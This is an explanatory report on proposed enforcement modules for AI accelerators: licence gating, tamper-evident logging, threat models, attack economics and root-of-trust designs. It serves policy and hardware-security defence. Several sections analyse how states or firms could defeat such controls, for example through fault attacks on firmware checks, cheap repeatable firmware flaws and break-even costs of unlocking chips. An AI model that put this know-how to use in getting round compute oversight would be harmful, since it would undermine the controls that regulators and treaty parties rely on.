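# Enforcement modules packaged with AI chips: tamper-evident logging and hardware gating of compute

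## What an enforcement module is and the hardware around it

An enforcement module is a small piece of hardware on or beside an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for AI arithmetic. It measures what the accelerator does, for example by counting arithmetic operations, and records the measurements in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also gates the accelerator, letting work proceed only while a valid permission is in force. The module has its own circuits and keys, so that people who distrust the accelerator's owner can still rely on it. Researchers have proposed such modules to enforce export controls on chips and to check whether AI developers comply with regulations or treaties. No accelerator maker appears to have announced a complete module by December 2026, but there are designs, some early prototype work, and a good deal of commercial hardware that performs some of these functions.

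In the gating design that Petrie (2025) sets out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a chip powers on with a usage allowance of zero and can do no useful work. It generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser, which might be a national regulator. The authoriser returns a licence, a short signed message valid only for that number. The chip checks the licence and raises its allowance by a set amount. Each operation then lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the chip stops until another licence arrives. If a thief ships the chip abroad, the authoriser can stop issuing licences without having to find it, and the chip will stop when its allowance runs out. Petrie chose this arrangement, a "deadman's switch", because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

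A module can measure, record or gate computation without doing all three. The chip in the example has a meter and a gate but no log, so it stops on time but leaves no record of what it computed. A module with a meter and a log but no gate supports claims about past use, such as how much computation went into a model, but can't restrict future use. Gating nearly always requires some measuring, because a permission has to expire after a set number of operations, clock cycles or hours. Designers can also link these functions. For example, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest granting each new licence only if auditors already have evidence that earlier use followed the rules.

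### The accelerator and its server

An AI chip is usually several pieces of silicon in one package. The largest, the compute die, does the arithmetic. In Nvidia's H100, the data-centre GPU that most of these proposals use as their example, the compute die has 80 billion transistors. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold intermediate results and the model's weights, which are the numbers it has learned. The die and memory sit on an interposer, a thin slab whose fine wiring moves data between them much faster than a circuit board could. Mounting separately made dies together in this way is called co-packaging, and a small die designed for it is called a chiplet. An enforcement module could be added to the package as another chiplet.

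The compute die also contains small general-purpose processors for housekeeping. Petrie and Aarne cite a report of 10 to 40 such cores on each Nvidia GPU. Some of these cores make up a system processor that communicates with the host's driver software and has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. HBM currently has little or no programmable logic, although its main manufacturers are trying to add some.

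Outside the package, fast direct links (Nvidia's are called NVLink) connect accelerators within a server or a rack. The host processor, an ordinary server CPU, runs the operating system and sends programs and data to the accelerator. A network card connects the server to the rest of the data centre. Recent cards process up to 800 gigabits per second, can encrypt that traffic, and can read the accelerator's memory directly. Operators use the management controller, a small separate computer, to switch the server on, monitor its power draw and repair it remotely. On some newer servers, this controller is a plug-in card that the operator can replace without changing the motherboard.

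Nearly all of this equipment belongs to the party the module is supposed to check. Chip security has mostly meant protecting a user's secrets from outsiders, but here the users themselves could be the attackers, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) stress in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the report of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. The owner can open the case and also administers the host processor, so software on the host can report whatever the owner likes.

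Scale is another difficulty. According to the same report, leading developers typically train their largest models on more than 100,000 accelerators, so a module on one accelerator has access to only a tiny part of the run. Describing a complete training run requires combining records from very many modules, with proof of which chip each record came from.

### Firmware, keys and signatures

Cryptography supplies that proof. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file or message. Changing one character changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches it. A symmetric key is a secret that two parties share and use to encrypt or authenticate messages to each other. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A nonce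 is a value used only once, like the random number in the example above. The reply has to match the nonce, so an old recorded reply cannot be passed off as a new one.

A chip that only checks licences can do so with a public key, so, as Petrie points out, an attacker who dissects it finds no secret to steal. With symmetric keys, every chip contains a secret. Petrie would still include some circuits of that type, since quantum computers may one day break the common public-key methods. A module that signs its own records must contain the private key, and an attacker who extracts that key can forge the log. Signed logging therefore requires hardware that can protect a secret, while checking licences with a public key does not.

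Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components. Under secure boot, the device checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware at start-up and refuses to run any that fails. Rollback protection uses a version number in secure memory to stop the owner from reinstalling an old release that is properly signed but has a known flaw. The chain of checks starts from the root of trust, the smallest hardware component that all the other checks assume works correctly. If the root of trust is faulty, later checks may not reveal it.

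Attestation conveys the result to an outside verifier. The hardware signs a statement of its identity and of the code it is running, usually given as a hash, and includes the verifier's nonce to show that the statement is fresh. This identifies the code but doesn't show whether the code is any good. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine's software, including the operating system, cannot read or change. This makes an attestation from a TEE more trustworthy than one from an ordinary program. Petrie and Aarne note that a TEE makes a workload record hard to falsify but does not stop the owner from running another, unrecorded program on the same hardware.

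The H100 already has versions of most of these features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey that draws here on work by the RAND Corporation, lists keys fused into the GPU at manufacture, secure boot, and attestation reports that a TEE on the host processor verifies. Nvidia built these features so that customers could process confidential data on machines they do not control. Petrie and Aarne observe that Nvidia does not claim the features withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They add that fault attacks, which disturb a circuit at the moment of a check, can make an unprotected device accept unsigned firmware.

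### How the proposal took shape

In October 2023, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips and asked for ideas on "hardware-based technical solutions" that might qualify a chip for an exemption, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Much of the current thinking about such solutions comes from two reports published in January 2024.

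*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, outlined a hardened "security module" for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and, where the rules required one, its operating licence were up to date. The report estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to finish the work, since their chips already had many of the parts, but it did not base this estimate on a prototype. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, examined the H100 GPU closely. According to Ansari's summary, the chip already had counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data transfers and power. The RAND report also described "offline licensing", under which a GPU with an expired licence drops to 1 per cent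 of its performance.

Petrie then described a way to support licensing without new chip hardware in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024). The design needs only firmware verification, rollback protection and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documents suggested that the H100 had all of these, so existing chips might support licensing within a year. Petrie concedes that attacks are possible, but argues that they could take expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

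A licence that runs out enforces one simple rule. The flexHEG memo of August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), asked for much more: a general-purpose processor that could check whatever rules a group of governments might agree on, and physical protection that nobody could get past without ruining the device. It described four layers:

- a secure processor to decide whether a job complies;
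- the inputs which that decision needs, such as the accelerator's instructions, its performance counters and a reliable clock;
- tamper detection, with a mechanism that permanently disables the chip;
- a power source that keeps the protection working when the chip is unplugged.

According to the memo, a concerted effort could produce "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), followed in the same month.

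The fullest statement came in April 2025, in a three-part series for ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), places the accelerator and a "guarantee processor" together inside a protective enclosure. Interference with the enclosure wipes the secret keys and, if the parties want, permanently disables the accelerator. The guarantee processor could also block the accelerator if the owner skips a compulsory firmware update, due perhaps every three months. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues were more guarded than the memo had been. They remained confident that some variant was feasible, but warned that early versions might have to compromise on security and on the sophistication of the rules, and they gave part of an appendix to feasibility problems in the original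 vision. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that uses high-resolution measurements of power consumption, but it is only a start on the measuring and is far from the full design.

Petrie's off-switch paper of September 2025 gave up flexible rules in favor of thousands of small, independent gating circuits spread across the accelerator die, preferably of several different designs, so that no single weakness would unlock the whole chip. Ansari's survey of April 2026 reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and placed on-chip metering, flexHEG's verifiable claims and embedded off-switches in the category "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. It rated mechanisms such as cloud billing records, power monitoring, site inspections and export controls as deployable, and none of these needs a new circuit on the chip. The ratings are based on published literature,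 not hardware tests, so they would miss unpublished work inside a chip company. They do agree with the other evidence that outsiders can verify.

### Related hardware that already ships

Phones have contained something similar for years. Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, ensures that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on the device. Many personal computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small component that stores keys and hashes of the software loaded at start-up, and some multiplayer games now use it to prevent cheating. Google uses its own hardware to check remotely that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. Intel On Demand is the closest thing on the market to a licence gate. According to O'Gara and colleagues, customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip.

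CNAS cites several of these products as evidence that on-chip governance is practical. They do show that security processors can ship in very large numbers and that a manufacturer can lock a function until someone presents the right signed message, but they are much weaker evidence that a module could resist a determined attacker. TPMs are usually attacked by game cheats or thieves, while an enforcement module could be attacked by a government with the chip in its own laboratory. CNAS concedes that makers of commercial versions do not typically design them to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

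The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to encrypt communications, is a bad precedent. It contained a back door for government officials and also had severe security flaws. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., cited it in 2025 when he said that the company's chips had no kill switches and never would. He argued that hard-wired, single-point controls are "permanent flaws" and a gift to hackers, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. His objection applies most strongly to secret mechanisms under one party's control. An open design that several parties can audit answers part of it, but an attacker might still learn to trigger any working gate.

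Nvidia has since made progress on measuring and reporting, but not on gating. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool for data-centre operators. The customer installs a software agent, which sends data on each GPU's health, use and location to a Nvidia-hosted service. The tool cannot disable a GPU, as Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, and at launch operators could decline to use it. The location feature relies on the security functions built into recent Nvidia chips and estimates distance from communication delays, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

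On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool, which by then covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Chip Security Act, still before Congress in December 2026, would likewise let authorities locate chips but not switch them off, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Fleet Intelligence uses hardware security features and takes some of the measurements that an enforcement module would, but it is not an enforcement module, because its agent runs on the customer's machine and nothing in it can stop a job.

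### What "tamper-proof" can mean

Writers on the subject often call for "tamper-proof" hardware, and Petrie and colleagues use the word for flexHEG's enclosure. The goal is clear, but the term is useless as a specification because no laboratory can test a device against every possible attack. Engineers can instead specify either of two narrower properties. If a device is tamper-evident, interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find. If it is tamper-responsive, it detects interference and reacts, for instance by erasing its keys or disabling the accelerator. A laboratory can test either property against a stated list of attacks and report how often the device missed an attack and how often it raised a false alarm.

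Certification already works roughly like this. FIPS 140 is an American standard for cryptographic hardware, and its highest rating is level 4. In early 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with that rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although somebody had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne could not say how the current devices would fare against a state-backed team. None of the four is an AI accelerator, and an enclosure for an accelerator would have to let out far more heat.

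Which property a module needs depends on its most important job. For records of past use, Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient if nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. Tamper evidence deters cheating only if someone can inspect the devices and potential cheats fear being caught. Ansari would make tamper evidence the general standard, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors rely on seals, cameras and visits and do not expect a seal to withstand force.

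The analogy works for logs but not for gates. A government that has decided to leave a treaty does not mind a broken seal, and its accelerators may have been running without limits for weeks by the time an inspector reports it. Promises about future use therefore need a tamper response that can disable the accelerator before the attacker gets control of it. This is harder to build because the device will probably need a battery to detect tampering when unplugged, and a false alarm could destroy a very expensive chip. CNAS proposed starting with tamper-evident chips as the feasible next step and working towards full "tamper-proofing" in later generations.

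## Deciding what the module must guarantee, and against whom

To choose between tamper evidence and tamper response, a designer needs to know who might attack the module and what they would gain. The choice depends largely on whether the adversary is covert, cheating only if it expects to escape detection, or overt, breaking the rules openly. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS similarly distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts and argued that each calls for different defences. Petrie and Aarne apply the distinction between covert and overt adversaries to four settings in which someone might use flexHEG.

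### Four settings and their attackers

In domestic oversight, a regulator checks whether AI developers in its own country follow the rules. Petrie and Aarne treat the developers as covert adversaries. A company that cheats has to keep the secret among a few trusted employees, since anyone who knows could become a whistleblower. It would therefore prefer methods it could later explain away, such as exploiting a firmware flaw or an ambiguity in the rules. If inspectors check chips at random, the company can physically tamper with only as many as it could plausibly report lost. Conspiracies can still grow fairly large, as at Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in modifications that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think software running in a TEE, with no new hardware, may be secure enough here, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort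 to break it.

In treaty verification, states check each other's claims about how they have used their chips. A cheating state would still act covertly, because one that broke the treaty openly would have no need to fake its records. But it could assign hundreds of specialists to the work, and its intelligence services have experience keeping secrets. It may also have helped to design or manufacture the module. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that steers the enclosure towards a design vulnerable to one type of laser attack. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines countermeasures against attacks at every stage from design to manufacture and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. The design and production of a treaty module therefore need scrutiny that a domestic regulator might be willing to skip.

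Treaty enforcement is harder because the module has to restrain a state that has already decided to break its commitments. Such a state might openly assign thousands of experts to defeat the module. They might be able to exploit a flaw in its logic on every accelerator the state owns, or they could turn a physical weakness into a routine process for disabling modules one by one.

When a developer uses the module to protect model weights, the attacker is an outsider or a rogue employee, and the accelerator's owner wants the module to work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide research agenda, proposes a tamper-resistant enclosure around a GPU that permits only inference (running a trained model). It concludes that protecting frontier weights from the best-resourced states would require specifications beyond the current FIPS 140 standard.

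Owners also need protection from the module itself. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could plant a back door that shuts down a rival's accelerators on a signal, or one that introduces small errors to slow the rival's research, much as the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. This risk is greatest in treaty enforcement, where the module must have the power to stop the chip. Sharing that power among several parties reduces the risk.

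### One chip or thousands

The settings also differ in how many modules an attacker has to defeat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) estimates that breaking rules on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips. A few would be enough to break rules on deployment or fine-tuning, though only on a small scale. Extracting a powerful model might take just one.

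These numbers determine how much random inspection can achieve. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body test about one in every 1,000 newly made devices. If it tests a share *p* of all devices and *n* of them are compromised, the chance that it picks at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the suggested rate, the chance is 1 per cent for ten compromised devices, 63 per cent for 1,000 and above 99.99 per cent for 10,000. The formula also applies to inspections of chips already in data centres. In both cases, picking a compromised device helps only if inspectors recognise the tampering. Random inspection can therefore do a lot to protect a limit on large training runs, but almost nothing to protect weights that a thief could extract through a single chip.

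Inspectors also need to know which chips exist and who holds them. Aarne and Petrie think a treaty could do without a chip registry only if every module were perfectly tamper-proof and could block every violation, and if nobody were worried about chips without modules. They consider this very unlikely in the early years.

### Past use and future use

Suppose a developer claims that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". To believe this claim about past use, a regulator needs to know that nobody altered the module or stole its signing key while it was recording. If the developer removes the module afterwards, the old records are still reliable, and the regulator will notice that new ones have stopped arriving. Tamper evidence is therefore enough for this claim, provided that a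 registry lets the regulator notice accelerators that report nothing.

A promise about future use is different because it has to hold even if the government changes its mind. Petrie and Aarne point out that a government's promise never to exceed a training limit without its treaty partners' consent isn't credible if that government can later disable the module and keep using the chip. So nobody should be able to remove the module and still have a working accelerator.

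That rules out some designs that would be fine for keeping records. A plug-in card that measures power can support a claim about the past, but the owner can unplug it and keep using the accelerator. Erasing the module's signing key when someone opens the enclosure prevents forged records, but the accelerator can still compute without the key. Removing or tampering with the module must therefore also stop the accelerator from working. FlexHEG would do this with a tamper response that permanently disables the chip. Petrie's off-switch design would instead have each gating circuit do a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or routing data, so that cutting out the circuit breaks the computation.

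### FlexHEG's design goals

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for a full flexHEG system, in six groups.

| Purpose | Design goals |
|---|---|
| Guarantees about past and future work (5 goals) | Run general-purpose logic; read data about the workload; keep accurate time; control use of the accelerator; check guarantees automatically |
| Security (4) | Protect against non-invasive attacks; resist invasive ones; keep communication confidential and authenticated; keep stored data confidential |
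| Flexibility (1) | Accept updates only through a secure process |
| Freedom from back doors (3) | Contain no hidden means of surveillance or control; contain no deliberate flaws; let third parties verify the system |
| Low burden on developers (9) | Add little cost or power use; work with existing cooling, racks and interconnects; barely slow communication between chips; raise few false alarms; preserve reliability; make compliance simple to show; leave development work largely undisturbed |
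| Timely deployment (3) | Be ready for large-scale use by 2027; work with different accelerators; allow integration at short notice |

Petrie and Aarne say that a system meeting only some of these goals could still be useful. A module that only keeps records, for example, doesn't need to control the accelerator. The 2027 date looks out of reach because no complete module appears to exist.

Some of the goals conflict. More sensitive tamper detection tends to raise more false alarms, and technicians often have to work on AI servers. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, which used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. A module that treated ordinary repairs as an attack and destroyed the accelerator would be unusable at that scale.

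The list gives no number that an engineer could test against for most of the goals, but Petrie and Aarne roughly guess how much extra cost developers would accept. They suggest 1 to 2 per cent in typical circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation requires the module, and 20 per cent if the project has high-level support. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $550,000 in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*, or about $69,000 per chip including its share of the server. At that price, the module could cost roughly $700 to $1,400 per chip in typical circumstances, $3,400 under regulation, and nearly $14,000 with high-level support. The true allowance would be somewhat larger, because Petrie and Aarne are considering the cost of the whole data centre.

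The lower tolerances may be too cautious. Aarne and Petrie think an increase from 5 to 10 per cent, to pay for duplicate components from rival blocs, "would not be fatal". Nvidia has told customers to expect price rises of more than 15 per cent on systems shipped from early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). If buyers accept that, they could presumably afford a module that adds 5 per cent to the cost, though a company would still object to a cost that its competitors avoided.

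### When an attack pays

Petrie and Aarne want the cost of getting around the module to exceed the benefit for most actors in most circumstances; they don't ask for perfect security. Let *F* be the fixed cost of developing an attack, including the laboratory, the staff and the chips ruined during practice. Let *c* be the cost of applying the attack to each further chip, and *v* the value to the attacker of each chip it unlocks. Unlocking *n* chips yields a profit of *n*(*v* − *c*) − *F*, which is positive only if *n* is greater than *F*/(*v* − *c*).

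All the inputs below are illustrative. *F* is set at $1 billion because that is about the budget of the main adversary Petrie considers, a clandestine, non-state project that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Nobody has published a measured value of *c* for an enforcement module.

| Case | *F* | *v* | *c* | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $1 billion | $30,000 | $5,000 | 40,000 |
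| B300 at its US price | $1 billion | $69,000 | $5,000 | about 15,600 |
| B300 at quoted Chinese prices | $1 billion | $375,000 | $5,000 | about 2,700 |
| Attack that is costly to repeat | $1 billion | $30,000 | $25,000 | 200,000 |
| Cheap, repeatable flaw | $1 million | $30,000 | $100 | 34 |

A chip's value varies greatly with the buyer. The Chinese figure comes from traders' quotes of about $3 million for an eight-chip server, which Hindustan Times attributes to the New York Post. The Post could not verify the listings, and some of the sellers may be scammers. But a higher price in China is plausible, because export controls make working chips scarce in the places where someone might want to unlock diverted ones.

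A chip's value also changes over its life, and it can rise. A B300 rented for $10.85 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A year of continuous rental at that rate would bring in about $95,000 before running costs, which is more than the chip's purchase price. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that customers renewing multiyear rentals of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. A designer who assumes that chips lose value as they age could therefore set the security requirement too low.

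Raising the cost per chip matters most once that cost is a large share of the chip's value. In the starting example, doubling *c* raises the break-even number only from 40,000 to 50,000, while doubling *F* raises it to 80,000. But as *c* approaches *v*, the break-even number grows without limit. A state with a million locked accelerators could spread a $1 billion attack over all of them at $1,000 each. This is a good argument for Petrie's thousands of separate gating circuits, which would force an attacker to repeat most of the work on every chip. Making attacks less reliable also raises the break-even number. If only half the attempts in the starting example produced a working chip, the attacker would have to attempt 100,000 chips to break even.

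Once someone finds a firmware flaw that is cheap to exploit on every chip, the module's expensive enclosure provides almost no protection. The designer should therefore spend heavily on keeping the module's logic small and well checked before paying for stronger physical defences.

Inspection also helps deter a covert adversary. If an attacker tampered with 40,000 chips to recover a $1 billion investment, inspectors who sampled one chip in 1,000 would examine about 40 of the tampered chips on average. But an attacker who needed only 34 chips would have a 97 per cent chance that none were sampled, and even if one were, a firmware exploit might leave nothing for inspectors to find.

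The calculation doesn't work for the theft of model weights, because the thief wants the model and the number of chips hardly matters. If the weights are worth more to the thief than *F* + *c*, attacking even one chip is profitable. The calculation also poorly predicts the behavior of a government that wants computing power for military reasons and doesn't much care about the market price.

### Tamper evidence as the standard

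Ansari argues for tamper evidence as the general standard by dividing attackers according to their resources. Commercial firms would mostly attack the logic, for instance by modifying firmware or disguising workloads. Well-resourced non-state groups could also physically attack selected chips with commercially available equipment. States have laboratories that can edit circuits and reverse-engineer whole chips, but Ansari claims such attacks "do not scale", because working on thousands of chips individually is economically implausible even for a state. Ansari sees a back door inserted during design or manufacture as the more serious danger from states. The module should therefore make cheating more expensive than compliance for firms and non-state groups, and leave evidence that inspectors can find if a state attacks it.

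This is a sensible standard for domestic oversight and treaty verification, where the attacker is covert. Against an overt state, the standard rests only on the claim that physical attacks don't scale, and Ansari offers no measured cost or speed to support that claim. Petrie and Aarne leave the question open, saying it depends on how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. If a workstation could free one chip a day, a hundred workstations would need almost three years to free 100,000 accelerators, roughly the number in the largest training runs. A thousand workstations would need just over three months. A flaw in the shared logic might free them all almost at once.

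Ansari also rates hardware off-switches as a strong fit for multilateral treaties, which is hard to reconcile with a tamper-evident standard. An off-switch matters most when a signatory has openly stopped complying, so a treaty that relies on off-switches needs modules that keep working against an overt attack, at least for a while. Petrie calls this the "ambitious" threat model and doesn't claim that the off-switch design would defeat it. A more realistic requirement would limit how many chips a state could free each month, so that the other parties had time to respond before it had enough for a large training run.

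## Choosing the module's parts and position

The module's position strongly affects how quickly a state could remove or disable it. The owner can pull out a plug-in card in minutes, but disabling a circuit on the compute die may require a laboratory. Position also determines what the module can measure and which companies have to help build it. Choosing the parts is easier because ordinary security chips already contain most of them.

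### The parts

A module that measures, records and gates needs at least these parts:

- **Processor.** It runs the rules. Two copies can run the same instructions in lockstep, with a circuit that raises an alarm if their results differ, so an attacker who disturbs one copy is easier to catch.
- **Boot memory.** This holds the first code the processor runs. The factory fixes it permanently, so any mistake in it lasts for the life of the chip.
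- **Random-number source.** It supplies nonces and keys. If an attacker could make it repeat an earlier nonce, an old licence would become valid again.
- **Clock.** The module needs one for any rule that depends on time. An owner who could slow the clock could make a 30-day licence last for months.
- **Protected non-volatile memory.** It keeps keys, firmware version numbers and counters while the power is off. If the owner could restore its earlier contents, a spent usage allowance would come back.
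- **Cryptographic engine.** It hashes, encrypts and signs. Dedicated circuits can do this while leaking less about the keys through timing and power draw than ordinary software does.
- **Control line.** It carries the module's decision to the accelerator. The accelerator should need a continuing "go" signal, so that cutting the line stops the chip.

O'Gara and colleagues also list secure meters, tamper protection and a secure power source. Combining all these parts for an AI accelerator is still a research project. IFP, an American think tank, calls for a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype that industry could then develop.

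### OpenTitan and Caliptra

According to Ansari, flexHEG's proponents recommend building the guarantee processor from an open-source root of trust such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Governments that distrust each other can each inspect an open design, but they still have to check that the factory built the processor to that design.

OpenTitan is the more complete of the two. Google developed it with an open-source community, and the non-profit company lowRISC maintains it. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the first production chip, made by Nuvoton, was shipping in Chromebooks by March 2026. Google expected to put the design into its data centres later that year. The datasheet for this version of OpenTitan, Earl Grey, lists lockstep cores, encryption and hashing engines, a random-number generator, one-time-programmable memory and a circuit that handles security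 alerts. OpenTitan therefore already has most of the parts listed above.

OpenTitan has also had unusually close scrutiny. The project runs more than 40,000 tests every night. *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, attacked the silicon in cooperation with the design teams. The work led to several hardening measures. That is a good sign for the process, but it also means that the design could still be hardened after heavy testing.

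Earl Grey is a separate chip, while a version called Darjeeling is built into a larger chip. OpenTitan says Darjeeling could also serve as the root of trust for an individual chiplet. It exchanges data with the surrounding chip through mailboxes and a controller that can copy memory directly. Its clocks and raw randomness come from an analogue block, which auditors would need to check as carefully as the processor. Some of Darjeeling's functions were still under development when the datasheet appeared. But according to OpenTitan's timeline, the chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had securely loaded secrets into a root of trust based on Darjeeling.

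Caliptra is a root-of-trust block for data-centre chips, including GPUs. Its founding companies are AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), so the largest accelerator designer is already involved. CHIPS Alliance's specification, also titled *Caliptra*, deliberately keeps the block's scope small. As a chip starts up, each stage of firmware hashes the next stage and stores the hash in Caliptra before running that stage. Caliptra later signs a report of those hashes with a key unique to the device. A newer "subsystem" mode also authorises the chip's other firmware before it runs.

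Both designs can establish what software a chip started with, but an enforcement module also has to track what the chip does afterwards. Neither design has a meter for arithmetic or a gate that can stop it. According to the CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's core is idle after start-up until another part of the chip sends it a request. In the older "passive" mode, Caliptra also depends on the rest of the chip to report hashes accurately, and the specification lists manipulated reports among the threats.

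More fundamentally, Caliptra and OpenTitan were not designed for the adversaries an enforcement module would face. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the package, which a government with a laboratory would certainly consider. OpenTitan lets a buyer take ownership of the chip and, as Google puts it, control "your own update schedule". That control appeals to cloud companies, but it is a serious flaw in a module meant to restrain its owner. A designer could instead give the ownership keys to a regulator or a group of treaty parties. Caliptra already requires both the vendor and the owner to sign its firmware, which is a start towards shared control.

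### How much computing power

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one streaming multiprocessor, one of the identical blocks that do the arithmetic in an Nvidia GPU. A chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation has 192 of these blocks, so the processor would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. It could pick a block without warning, redo its calculation and compare the results. If 1 per cent of the reported work were false, 500 random checks would have more than a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false result.

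Darjeeling's small core would be about 10,000 times too slow to meet this target. The H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so one block's share, 1/192 of the total, is about 10 trillion per second. Darjeeling's datasheet gives 1 GHz as an example clock speed, and the core executes at most one instruction per clock cycle, or a billion per second. At that rate, it would take roughly ten seconds to repeat a thousandth of a second of one block's work.

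The designer therefore has to either accept far fewer checks or add arithmetic hardware to the root of trust, which gives auditors much more to examine. A module that only checks licences and keeps counts can avoid this problem. Ansari reports that each of the gating circuits in Petrie's off-switch design would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. The 1/192 target makes sense only if someone needs to verify the arithmetic, in which case the module must also sit where it can read the inputs and outputs.

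### Six positions compared

Petrie and Aarne discuss all six positions in the table, though they say more about what a module could monitor from each one than about what it could stop.

| Position | What it sees | What it can stop | How easily the owner can separate it | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the compute die | Potentially anything inside the chip | Single operations or the whole chip | Very hard; requires editing the circuit | Accelerator designer |
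| Chiplet in the package | Traffic routed through it, plus what the compute die reports | That traffic, or the whole chip if the die waits for its signal | Hard; requires opening and rewiring the package | Accelerator designer and packaging company |
| In the HBM stack | Weights and results held in that stack | Access to the stored data | Hard, unless an ordinary stack will work in its place | HBM maker, and the accelerator designer to block substitutes |
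| Network card | Traffic to other servers; possibly HBM contents | Work spread over many servers | Easy, unless other hardware insists on that card | Card maker and data-centre operator |
| Board-level management card | Power draw and board data; possibly HBM contents | Power to the server | Very easy; it is a plug-in card | Server maker or operator |
| Firmware on existing cores | Whatever those cores can read | Jobs or the whole chip | No part to remove, but an attacker may bypass or replace the firmware | Accelerator designer, who signs the firmware |

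### On the compute die

A circuit on the compute die has the best access, and the foundry makes it from the same mask (the template for the chip's circuits) as the accelerator, so nobody can buy an accelerator without it. Petrie and Aarne expect that physical tampering would require something like a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and redraw microscopic circuits. The disadvantage is that the accelerator's designer has to add the circuit to every product, and chips with the circuit would take years to replace those already in use. Auditing is also harder because the die is full of trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the module in a distinct block whose design the company can publish. That helps, but someone still has to confirm that the wires entering the block carry what the company says they do.

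*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence from real silicon. Researchers from Microsoft and the British chip company Graphcore added security circuits to Graphcore's GC200 accelerator, which was manufactured in 2020. The circuits isolate a customer's job from the host processor, encrypt all traffic between the host and the accelerator, and let the accelerator attest to the code it is running. They take up less than 1 per cent of the chip and slowed training by less than 5 per cent in tests on a development board.

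The researchers put the root of trust in a separate chip on the circuit board because of constraints on the prototype. That left its link to the accelerator open to physical attack, so they recommend moving the root of trust onto the accelerator die in later generations. The Caliptra specification also says that a reasonably skilled attacker can bypass a separate root of trust by inserting a device on the wires it uses, while one inside the chip is much harder to defeat. Graphcore's circuits protect a customer's secrets and don't meter or ration computation, so the prototype doesn't show that an enforcement module works. It does suggest that such a module can use little silicon and slow the chip only slightly.

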